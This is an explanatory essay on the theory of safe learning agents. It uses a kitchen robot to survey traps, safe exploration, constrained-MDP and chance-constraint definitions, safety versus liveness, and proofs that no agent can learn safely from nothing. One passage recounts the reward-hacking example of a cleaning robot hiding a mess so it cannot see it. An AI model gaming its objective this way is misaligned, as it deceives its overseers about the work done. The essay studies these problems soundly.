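# Is There a General Theory of Safety for Learning Agents, and What Would It Need to Cover?

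## What would a general theory of safety for learning agents be?

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and changes its behaviour in response. Examples include a robot arm that improves its grip with practice and a trading program that adjusts to its losses. A learning agent has to act before it knows what its actions do, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. A theory of safety for learning agents would consist of conditions under which an agent avoids permanent mistakes while still learning to do something useful, and a proof that those conditions suffice.

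Control engineers, learning theorists and AI researchers have all proved results of this kind, for different machines and from different assumptions. We don't yet know whether one theory could cover them all. The question has some practical importance. Casper and Mindermann (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI agents, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on their surroundings, and that doubts about their reliability have become a barrier to adoption.

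### The basic concepts

Suppose a household robot clears tables and washes up, but has no list of what breaks. It has to find out which things in the kitchen it can grip hard, stack or drop into the sink.

The robot is the agent, and the environment is everything it acts on, including the crockery, the taps, the people and the cat. At each step, the environment is in some state (a wine glass on the table, the gripper empty), the robot takes an action (close the gripper with a certain force), and the environment moves to a new state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action, given what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores each step, say plus 1 for a clean object back on the shelf and minus 20 for a broken one. The designers choose these numbers, and the agent's task is to maximize their total.

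The standard mathematical model of this arrangement is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives the usual definition. At time t the agent observes the state s(t), and its policy π selects the action a(t) = π(s(t)). The world then moves to the next state with probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)), and the agent receives the reward R(s(t), a(t)). The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over T steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails if the state records that a glass is on the table but not that the robot cracked it yesterday, because the crack affects what happens when the robot next picks it up.

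In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities P at the start and has to estimate them from experience. To do this it has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows but provide information. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 5 percent, a robot that makes a thousand grips a week will choose its grip force at random about fifty times.

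Theorists usually score a learner by its regret, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and some reference policy. For the robot, the reference might be a careful housekeeper. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than time. If the robot's regret grows as the square root of the number of steps, it is 100 points behind the housekeeper after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points behind after a million, but its average loss per step has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. In the long run, the robot does as well as the housekeeper on average.

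Most proofs of sublinear regret assume that the agent can recover from any error, which is not true in a kitchen. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions makes this assumption. Either rewards are bounded and nothing carries over from one choice to the next, or the environment resets after each episode, or the agent can get from any state to any other. With resets, a glass that the robot breaks in one episode is whole again in the next. Suppose instead that the robot permanently burns out its only motor at step 100, when it could have gone on earning one point per step. From then on its regret rises by one point at every step, and its average regret tends to one instead of zero, whatever it learns later. A state from which good long-run reward is out of reach is called a trap.

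Liaw and Plaut use the word "catastrophe" for an error that nobody can repair. "Irreparable" differs slightly from "irreversible". Breaking a supermarket tumbler is irreversible but not irreparable, because its owner can buy another just like it. Breaking a grandmother's vase is both, because no purchase can replace it.

### Three problems in one kitchen

Researchers have mostly studied the robot's difficulties as three separate problems. One is safe exploration, which means learning about an environment without causing a catastrophe in the process. A sensible robot would try a new grip on a plastic cup before trying it on crystal, but someone has to express that caution as a rule.

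A safe fallback is what the agent does when it can't tell whether its chosen action is safe. It might freeze, set down whatever it is holding, or call a person. None of these is always safe. For example, a robot that freezes while tilting a full tray will drop the tray. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated walking robots with a ready-made recovery policy that takes over when the robot nears a fall. In one of the simulated walkers, recovery policies below a certain quality led to roughly three times as many falls as the same kind of learner had without one, and the robot also failed to learn its task.

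The remaining problem is robustness to unknown unknowns, which are dangers that neither the designers nor the agent's model describes in advance.

In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that only ever held mugs and ingredients. After delivery, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well. More training of the same kind would not settle the question. The designers could add vases to the training data, but the next house might have some other unfamiliar object on the counter, such as a violin.

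The robot could explore by nudging the vase to see what happens, which might break it. It could fall back on stopping and waiting, which is a good choice only if nothing urgent is happening, such as a kettle boiling over. Or it could fail to notice anything unusual and sweep its arm across the surface as it always has. The problems of exploring safely, choosing a fallback and detecting unfamiliar situations depend on each other. To explore safely, the robot needs a safe fallback. The fallback needs a trigger that works in situations the robot has never met. What counts as unfamiliar depends on the robot's experience, which it gets by exploring. A proof about one of these problems that assumes the other two are solved may be correct and still not guarantee that the robot is safe in the kitchen.

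### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich gave "unknown unknowns" a more definite sense than it has in everyday use by dividing the history of AI according to the kind of ignorance researchers tried to handle. From 1958 to 1984 they worked on known knowns in checkers, chess and toy worlds of blocks, where the program had every fact and lacked only the time to reason through them. Around 1980 they began to take on known unknowns in applications such as medical diagnosis, by listing the uncertain variables, defining a joint probability distribution over them, and updating it on the evidence. In 2017 Dietterich thought a third period, that of unknown unknowns, had begun, in which systems must act robustly amid phenomena that their models leave out entirely. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, an undated research proposal, has the same three stages and describes an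 open world as one in which the agent does not model most aspects of its environment.

The robot knows how to stack plates of known sizes, so this is a known known. The force that will crush a particular tumbler is a known unknown, for which the robot can hold a range of estimates and narrow it. Now suppose the robot's state has variables for shape, weight and position but none for temperature. A glass straight from the freezer shatters under the hot tap, while one from the cupboard doesn't. To the robot, these are the same action in the same state, so it attributes the difference to chance.

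This is an unknown unknown by the definition in Dietterich's 2017 article, because the system's model cannot represent it. Dietterich's 2024 lecture in *AI in Open Worlds* makes a finer division into four regions: what the task requires, what the system can represent, what the designers know, and what is possible. The robot's model doesn't cover the cold glass, but engineers understand the problem well and can fix it by adding a thermometer. The hard case is something that neither the model nor the engineers' knowledge covers, such as a self-heating mug that came on the market two years after the robot left the factory and has a battery that catches fire in dishwater. Only this case is an unknown unknown in the strict sense.

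Dietterich gives two reasons not to build a complete model. First, nobody can list all the preconditions of an action or all its consequences. The classic example of a precondition is that a car will start only if there is no potato in the tailpipe. Second, even if someone could list them all, the model would be so complex that learning its parameters would take an enormous amount of data, since error tends to rise with a model's complexity and fall with the number of examples.

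A learning system is often confident about unfamiliar inputs, so low confidence is not a reliable way to detect them. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* puts this as "uncertain is not unknown", and Dietterich's group encountered the problem when they trained a vision system to sort photographs of freshwater insects into 54 kinds. Real samples from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other species. Because the classifier had divided the whole space of possible images among its 54 kinds, it had to label a leaf as an insect, sometimes with high confidence.

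Economists disagree about whether all uncertainty can be treated as ordinary probability. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) traces the dispute to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues side with Knight. They argue that the Markov decision process (MDP) framework, as researchers normally use it, excludes unmeasurable uncertainty by assuming that the world after deployment is the same as the world in training and will stay that way.

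Friedman's reply seems to miss the difficulty of designing an agent. An engineer can reserve 2 percent for "something else", but that entry does not tell the robot which action avoids it, and safety depends on the choice of action. Large models trained on most of what people have written help in part. Dietterich judged in 2024 that such a model can represent nearly everything its designers know, though what it has learned may be unreliable. That closes much of the gap between what designers know and what the robot can represent, which was the problem with the cold glass. It does not help with the mug, because the designers did not know about that problem themselves.

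### The 2016 agenda

The phrase "safe learning agents" is older than most of the methods it now describes. AAAI, the American AI society, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents* in 2002, with papers on control theory, logic-based agents and how primates learn without getting hurt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the division of labour that most researchers inherited. It covers accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend, and uses an office cleaning robot as its running example.

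"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by cause, using a cleaning robot as its example. If the designers specify the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or cover up a mess so that it can't see it (reward hacking). If the objective is right but takes too many resources to evaluate often, the problem is oversight. The last two problems arise even with a correct objective, because the agent's beliefs are poor. One is safe exploration. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The other is distributional shift, a difference between the situations in training and in use, as when the robot brings harsh factory cleaning methods into an office.

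Amodei and colleagues discussed safe fallback under two other headings. Under safe exploration, it was a trusted policy that can rescue an exploring agent, and under distributional shift, it was a possible response when a system detects that its situation is unfamiliar. They noted that methods for deploying conservative policies existed, but that to their knowledge nobody had yet combined them with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A robot helicopter can carry a hard-coded routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground, and this works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues thought such hard-coding was unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid. They concluded by calling for a "unified approach" in place of case-by-case fixes, but their paper listed problems and did not attempt to develop one.

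### Five questions

A theory of safety for learning agents would be general if the separate safety methods followed from it as special cases. For example, we could derive from it a rule for keeping a robot's arm away from fragile objects when the robot has a full list of them, and a rule for when the robot should ask for help if a housekeeper is on call. To judge how close a result comes to such a theory, we need to know what it guarantees, in which environments, what prior knowledge or help it requires, how much usefulness the agent loses, and whether anyone can check that its assumptions hold.

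Researchers use "safe" to describe quite different guarantees. Liaw and Plaut distinguish work that adds a constraint to the reward, such as that no glass may break, from work that treats safety as part of earning reward, so that an agent in a trap fails because it earns so little. A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the constraint but has high regret. A robot that breaks glasses less and less often over the years can have sublinear regret, even though it violates the constraint as soon as it breaks one glass.

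A theorem also holds only for some class of environments. If that class contains only environments that reset, the theorem covers a simulator but very little of what happens in a house. Lehman and colleagues would also ask whether the theorem allows the environment to change after training.

Liaw and Plaut sort the theoretical work by what it assumes the agent has at the start. Some papers assume that the agent knows the safety constraint in advance, others that it has an action known to be safe, and others that it can ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) what to do. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that can discover a fatal action only by taking it cannot be sure of surviving. But a theorem that assumes a mentor doesn't help a builder who has a reliable stop button and no mentor.

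Caution can make a system reject things it knows, as the insect classifier shows. Dietterich's group let it decline to answer when its confidence was low. At the best balance they found, it rejected 20 percent of the insects it knew and accepted 20 percent of the things it didn't. A robot with the same error rates would stop at one in five familiar cups and handle one in five strange objects as if it recognized them. Dietterich called the rate unacceptable even for sorting insects, where mistakes don't hurt anyone.

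Whether assumptions can be checked gets the least attention in proofs, which can simply assume what they need. Amodei and colleagues discussed a standard assumption about distributional shift, that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between an input and its right answer stays fixed. They called it very strong and untestable, and thought its untestability was worse for safety because a system that relies on it can fail silently. They preferred what they called weaker contracts, promises that rest on conditions engineers can reason about. One such condition is that a known, conservative policy can always bring the robot back to a safe position, which an engineer can at least test on the robot at hand. The owner, however, has to take it on trust that everything shaped like a tumbler breaks like one.

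## What should such a theory guarantee?

To prove that the kitchen robot is safe, we first have to define "safe." Researchers use several mathematical definitions, and a robot that meets one can fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven, each of which keeps the usual aim of maximizing expected reward and adds a condition that the policy must meet.

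### Limits on expected cost

The most popular condition comes from the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each step has a cost c(t) as well as a reward. The designers choose a budget B, and a policy is acceptable if

E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ B,

where E is the expected value over all the ways a run could go. This is convenient because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward. An algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, maximize the difference by standard methods, and raise the multiple whenever the policy is over budget.

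Suppose the budget is 1 per day, a broken tumbler costs 1 and a kitchen fire costs 1,000. A robot that breaks one tumbler every day is within budget. So is a robot that never breaks a tumbler but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of burning the kitchen down, because its expected cost is also 1 per day. Raising the cost of a fire to a million would still allow an average of one fire in a million days, and no finite cost brings the permitted number to zero.

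*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a similar example with a budget of 25. If 90 runs out of 100 have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10, well within budget, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The usual algorithms don't correct this during training because they adjust their penalty based only on the mean.

The spread can be wide even in a tiny problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the damage. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn five points on average, but the second does no damage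 in one run out of six and 20 units or more in about one run out of 38.

A budget for the whole run can also allow bad behaviour in particular circumstances, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out. Suppose a child comes into the kitchen on one day in a hundred, and the robot is careless only on those days. Its expected cost over all days may be small enough to meet the budget, even though the child is at risk on every visit.

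### Limits on probability

Instead of limiting average harm, designers can limit the probability that anything goes wrong. They first declare a failure set F, the states that the agent must never enter. A chance constraint then requires that

P(s(t) is in F for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ,

with δ set to, say, 1 in 10,000. If T is one day, this rules out the robot that starts a fire one day in a thousand. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop a training method that can handle such constraints and tried it on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though the practical version did not meet every assumption of their theorems.

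If each step spent in F has a cost of 1, a budget of δ on expected cost is stricter than a chance constraint that limits the probability of ever entering F to δ. The budget guarantees the chance constraint because the probability of entering F is at most the expected number of steps spent there. But a system can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the budget. Suppose a walking robot has a 1 percent chance of falling and lies on the floor for 50 steps if it does. It meets a 1 percent chance constraint, but its expected number of steps on the floor is 0.5, fifty times a budget of 0.01.

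A chance constraint ignores how bad a failure is, because it only counts whether one happened. If F contains both broken tumblers and fires, the constraint treats a 1 percent chance of a fire the same as a 1 percent chance of a broken tumbler. It also places no limit on what the robot does after its first failure, so once the robot has broken one glass, breaking the rest doesn't count against it. The chance of failure also depends heavily on the length of the run. A 1 percent chance each day, independent of other days, becomes a 97 percent chance of at least one failure over a year.

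The strictest version sets δ to zero and T to infinity. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a "safety-critical MDP" by the condition

P(s(t) is outside F for all t) = 1.

They argue that constrained MDPs still permit rare catastrophes, and they prove that a suitable safety filter can enforce the stricter condition. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also argues for requiring an expected cost of zero. If costs are non-negative, this means that unsafe events have probability zero, so designers don't have to choose an acceptable level of risk. With a positive budget they do, and because the amount of violation an algorithm needs to learn varies by task, they may choose whatever level makes training work.

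Sometimes no policy can meet a requirement of probability one. If the gripper's motor seizes once in a billion grips, a robot that carries a glass carefully across a stone floor violates the condition, and so does one that carries it carelessly. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer the careful robot. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot starts in a state from which some policy can keep it out of F forever. That assumption is reasonable if engineers can bound every disturbance. If a child runs into the arm with more force than they assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

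Wachi and colleagues worked out which of these conditions are special cases of others. They tracked how much of the budget remains, which turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step. For example, a robot with a damage budget of 5 that has already done 3 units of damage may do at most 2 more on its next step. With this method, they reduced six of the seven conditions to two general forms, one about expected values and one about events of probability one. The seventh, the chance constraint, fitted only approximately, through a stricter condition that implies it, so no single definition yet covers all seven.

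They also sort algorithms by when the condition holds. Algorithms for cost budgets are usually guaranteed to meet the budget only after learning has converged, which does little to protect someone's glasses while a robot is learning around them. Mestres and colleagues bound the violation throughout training, but their bound becomes less likely to hold as the number of policy updates rises.

### Limits on the worst moment

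For some quantities, a total means very little. A gripper that squeezes a glass a hundred times with a force of 2 newtons does no harm, while a single squeeze of 200 newtons shatters it, and the totals are the same. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits the peak, requiring that

max over t of c(s(t)) ≤ b.

Control engineers often also take the maximum over every disturbance and every value of the unknown quantities, which gives a worst-case peak that involves no probabilities.

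That is also its weakness. Suppose one robot always squeezes with 9 newtons, and another squeezes with 1 newton but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of squeezing with 10. The first robot has the lower worst-case peak, though nearly any owner would choose the second. "Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning" notes that a peak constraint can be pessimistic and is hard to evaluate because it depends on predicting future states.

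### Survival over a long run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from the chance of getting through the whole run. Let μ(t) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving all T steps is

μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each factor already takes the past into account.

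Small risks accumulate quickly over many steps. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe at each step has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of staying safe for 1,000 steps, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying safe for 10,000.

Learning may not help enough. Suppose the robot improves with practice, so that its risk at step t is 1/(t+1). Its average risk per step tends to zero, which is all that sublinear regret requires. Its chance of survival is

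1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1),

which also tends to zero. The robot becomes safer every day and is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, because the risks add up to a total that grows without limit.

Keeping the total risk constant as the run gets longer isn't enough either. A risk of 0.1 percent per step over 1,000 steps and a risk of 0.01 percent per step over 10,000 steps both add up to 1 and leave a 37 percent chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require what they call subconstant regret, which means that the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's has to go to zero as the run gets longer. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's average risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

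Measuring an agent's regret against a mentor can mislead when the mentor is fallible. A mentor who is 99.9 percent safe per step has only a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Even the most reckless agent's chance can be at most 1 in 22,000 lower, so its regret is tiny. Plaut and colleagues also prove a subconstant regret bound for the sum of the per-step survival chances, which is more informative here because an agent that takes large extra risks at many steps has a large shortfall in the sum.

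### Low regret does not imply a low peak

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, August 2026) proves that a guarantee of low regret does not imply a guarantee of safety in the worst case, or vice versa, even in one of the simplest problems in control.

Let x(t) be a single number that should stay near zero, such as the tilt of a tray. It changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

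where u(t) is the controller's correction and w(t) is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The constant a describes how the tilt would develop if left alone. The controller knows only that a lies between −Δ and Δ. It has to keep the largest tilt as small as possible for the worst a and the worst disturbances.

Ho shows that the best achievable peak is exactly 1 + Δ. The tray starts level, so a has no effect at first, and a disturbance can tilt it to 1 without revealing anything about a. At the next step the controller has to act with no information about even the sign of a, and in the worst case the tilt reaches 1 + Δ. That jump reveals a exactly, and afterwards the controller can keep the tilt within 1. The optimal controller tracks which values of a fit its observations and acts as if the midpoint of that range were correct, without ever experimenting to learn a.

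Regret can be measured as the number of extra steps on which the tilt is noticeably above 1, compared with a controller that knows a from the start. Ho modifies the optimal controller by adding jolts that become larger and rarer, for example at steps 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After the first, each jolt adds at most three such steps, so the regret grows only as fast as log log T, and wider spacing makes it grow even more slowly. But the jolts and the peak both grow without limit.

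The optimal controller can also have bad regret. Let the cost be the size of the tilt, let a equal 1, and let the only disturbance be an initial one of 1/(Δ+1). The controller's midpoint estimate of a is 0, so it makes no correction and the tilt stays where it is. The tilt is so small that every value of a still fits the observations, so the estimate stays at 0. A controller given the true value of a would level the tray at once. The optimal controller's regret is therefore (T−1)/(Δ+1), which is linear in T. With Δ = 4, the tray stays tilted by 0.2 forever and the regret after a million steps is about 200,000, although the tilt can never exceed 5.

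Ho proves that both results also hold without switching between two costs, when the cost is always the size of the tilt. In that case, the jolting controller's regret grows as the square root of T.

The tray has only one dimension, and Ho leaves the exact peak in higher dimensions open, but a simple system is enough for a counterexample. Slowly growing regret alone therefore cannot guarantee a bounded peak across any class of environments that includes the tray. The survival product is less vulnerable to the jolting trick, because a single step with no chance of survival makes the whole product zero, however long the run.

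### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew a related distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of his examples, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property is that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one, and this holds even if both processes do nothing.

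*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P. "The robot never breaks the vase" is a safety property, because once the vase is broken, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually washes every plate" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has delayed, it could still wash them all.

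Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, take any property P, and let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. Let L contain every run except those in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property, because if some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

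Staying out of the failure set is a safety property in this sense, and chance constraints specify how likely this must be. A limit on expected cost applies to the average over possible runs, so it is not a property that a single run can violate. "Average reward eventually approaches the housekeeper's" is a liveness property, because no finite stretch of bad behaviour rules it out. This is one way to see why good long-run averages don't prevent early disasters.

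Under the definition of liveness, any sequence of states is a possible continuation, even a physically impossible one. After the robot burns out its only motor, it has not yet violated "eventually washes every plate", because one can still write down a sequence in which it washes them all. To rule out such traps, designers have to state a safety property, such as "the motor never burns out".

In *Session 9 Liveness*, an online tutorial, Lamport observes that a program that never enters the risky part of its code trivially satisfies the safety property for that part. Similarly, the robot that stays in its charging dock never drops a glass. So a theory of safe learning also needs to guarantee that the agent is useful. The natural guarantee is that the agent eventually does about as well as the best policy that meets the safety condition. Comparing it with the best policy overall, safe or not,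 would penalize it for refusing dangerous shortcuts. If the agent can ask for help, it also has to ask less often as it learns, because otherwise it saves the mentor little work.

Doing nothing can violate a safety property, however. Lamport notes that a liveness property with a deadline becomes a safety property, because once the deadline has passed, anyone can check whether the agent met it. "The robot takes the pan off the flame within two minutes" is a safety property, and a robot that stays in its dock violates it. Whether inaction counts as safe depends on whether the designers included the dangers of neglect in the specification.

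### Specified and unspecified dangers

Alpern and Schneider place almost no restriction on what the bad thing in a safety property can be, and they remark that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. Designers therefore have to define what counts as bad, using the cost function in a constrained MDP or the failure set in a chance constraint. A danger is specified if their definition covers it.

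Even with a complete list of dangers, the robot faces known unknowns, such as how hard it can squeeze a glass without breaking it. With an incomplete list, the robot can meet its safety condition and still do serious damage. If the failure set contains broken glass but not burning batteries, the robot can start a fire by putting the self-heating mug in the dishwater and still satisfy the requirement to stay out of the failure set with probability one.

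Designers can't always fix this by making the list longer. A failure set can distinguish only the states that the robot's model distinguishes, so a longer list would not help with the cold glass under the hot tap. Designers could count every unfamiliar state as a failure, but then a robot delivered to a new house would start in a failure state.

A definition of safety can include dangers that nobody has listed. The survival product does this because μ(t) is the true chance of avoiding catastrophe of any kind. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor does safely in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. In their model the agent never observes μ, though, so the robot needs some other source of information, such as a housekeeper who would keep a mug with a battery out of the sink but has never thought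 to write that down.

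## Why can no agent learn safely from nothing?

Suppose the kitchen robot finds two identical, unlabelled bottles under the sink. One contains washing-up liquid, and the other contains an acid that will permanently destroy its arms. The robot needs washing-up liquid to do its job, and nothing it has seen indicates which bottle is which. However well it reasons, its first choice is a guess. A short proof shows that every possible agent faces this limit.

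### Two mirror-image worlds

Let action a be using the left bottle and action b be using the right one. In World 1, the robot earns one point per step for as long as it sticks to a, but b destroys its arms, and it never earns another point. In World 2, the effects of a and b are swapped. The robot doesn't know which world it is in.

Let p be the probability that the robot's first action is a. This probability is the same in both worlds because the robot hasn't yet observed any difference between them. The best policy earns T points over T steps in either world. In World 1, the robot picks b with probability 1 − p and then earns nothing, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. In World 2, its expected regret is at least pT. These two bounds add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. Therefore no agent can have sublinear regret in both worlds.

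A robot that tosses a coin achieves this bound exactly. If it survives the first step, it knows which world it is in and makes no further mistakes, but it can learn this only by taking the risk. With ten bottles, only one of them harmless, the worst-case regret is at least 0.9T.

If the robot also knows one safe action, it can stay safe, but it still can't learn to do the job well. Suppose it can wash up with plain water, which earns r points per step, where r is less than 1. Then it can survive in both worlds by never opening a bottle. But it loses 1 − r points at every step compared with the best policy, so its regret is still linear. Waiting doesn't help, because washing with water provides no information about the bottles.

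This argument dates back at least to Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in which an agent's first output sends it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Hutter noted in a 2005 book that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. The version with actions a and b comes from Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent risks a great loss whether it ignores the action or tries it.

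A crude model can also hide a trap that appears in the agent's own training data. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies robot planners that predict a single, average outcome for each plan. In one example, the direct route to a goal takes 10 time steps but crosses thin ice. Half the time the ice breaks, and the robot is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. The planner averages "crossed" and "fell in" into a state between the two, in which nothing has gone wrong, so it crosses. Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that instead samples several possible outcomes for each plan. Some of these include the fall, so it takes the detour.

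### Judging an agent from where it stands

Hutter thought it unfair to deduct T points from an agent for one uninformed guess, and suggested counting the guess as a single wrong decision. An agent would then be a good learner if the proportion of wrong decisions it makes tends to zero. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) developed this idea into two precise definitions.

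Both definitions use the value of a policy, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let h(t) be everything that has happened before step t. Let V(h(t)) be the value of the agent's policy from that point, and V\*(h(t)) the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

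V\*(h(t)) − V(h(t)) → 0 with probability 1

as t grows. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to zero, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

Both values are measured from the agent's actual position, however it got there. Once the acid has destroyed the robot's arms, the best possible policy and the robot's own policy both earn nothing, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted this consequence and thought it was probably unavoidable when environments contain traps.

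Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under any computable discounting rule, no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that a randomized policy can, provided the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Randomness helps because it lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore infinitely many times, even though that probability tends to zero.

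### Why the curious agent destroys itself

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), the same three researchers, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, then examined what happens to an agent that meets the standard. Their one assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven, is that the agent can never reach a position where it can expect almost the maximum reward from then on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward on infinitely many individual steps.

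From this assumption they prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the robot has stuck a fork in the toaster three times without harm and never does it again, although the toaster is there every morning. Now imagine a world identical to the real one, except that a fourth fork in the toaster brings the maximum reward forever. This world is absurd but computable, since a program only has to count forks. The robot never tries a fourth fork, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the imaginary world, the best policy each morning is to use the fork, and that policy has a value of 1. The robot's own policy has a lower value, because its rewards are those of the real world, where No Heaven holds. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal in the imaginary world and doesn't meet the definition.

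The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of forks, so the robot has to keep sticking forks in the toaster forever. The argument also covers longer sequences of actions. Suppose a computer program can describe a way of behaving, and a recognizable situation in which the agent could behave that way keeps coming up. Then, for any number of steps, the agent will behave that way for that many steps in a row infinitely often.

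One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. It seemed very unlikely, but only jumping could settle the question, and not jumping might have meant missing out on something wonderful every day. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump because it cannot otherwise rule out that loss.

The main theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring and some way of behaving for a fixed number of steps from there would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. The agent will behave that way infinitely often. After n separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero. If ε is 1 percent, this probability is below 1 percent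 after 500 attempts.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed, or from some time on it has no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, even with a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the physical world that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which either the event happens or the share of time when it is accessible shrinks toward zero.

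Less drastic events can become inaccessible without harm. If the owner locks the toaster in a cupboard, the robot can no longer stick a fork in it but can still do nearly all its work. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the disaster might come long after the robot would have worn out. And it applies only to agents that are guaranteed to do well in every computable world, including worlds where sticking a fork in a toaster brings a huge reward. Designers can avoid the theorem by ruling out such worlds in advance, but then the agent isn't learning from nothing.

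Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. Otherwise it picks the action it believes is best. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, Inq and two other exploring agents, while deferring on about 7 percent of steps.

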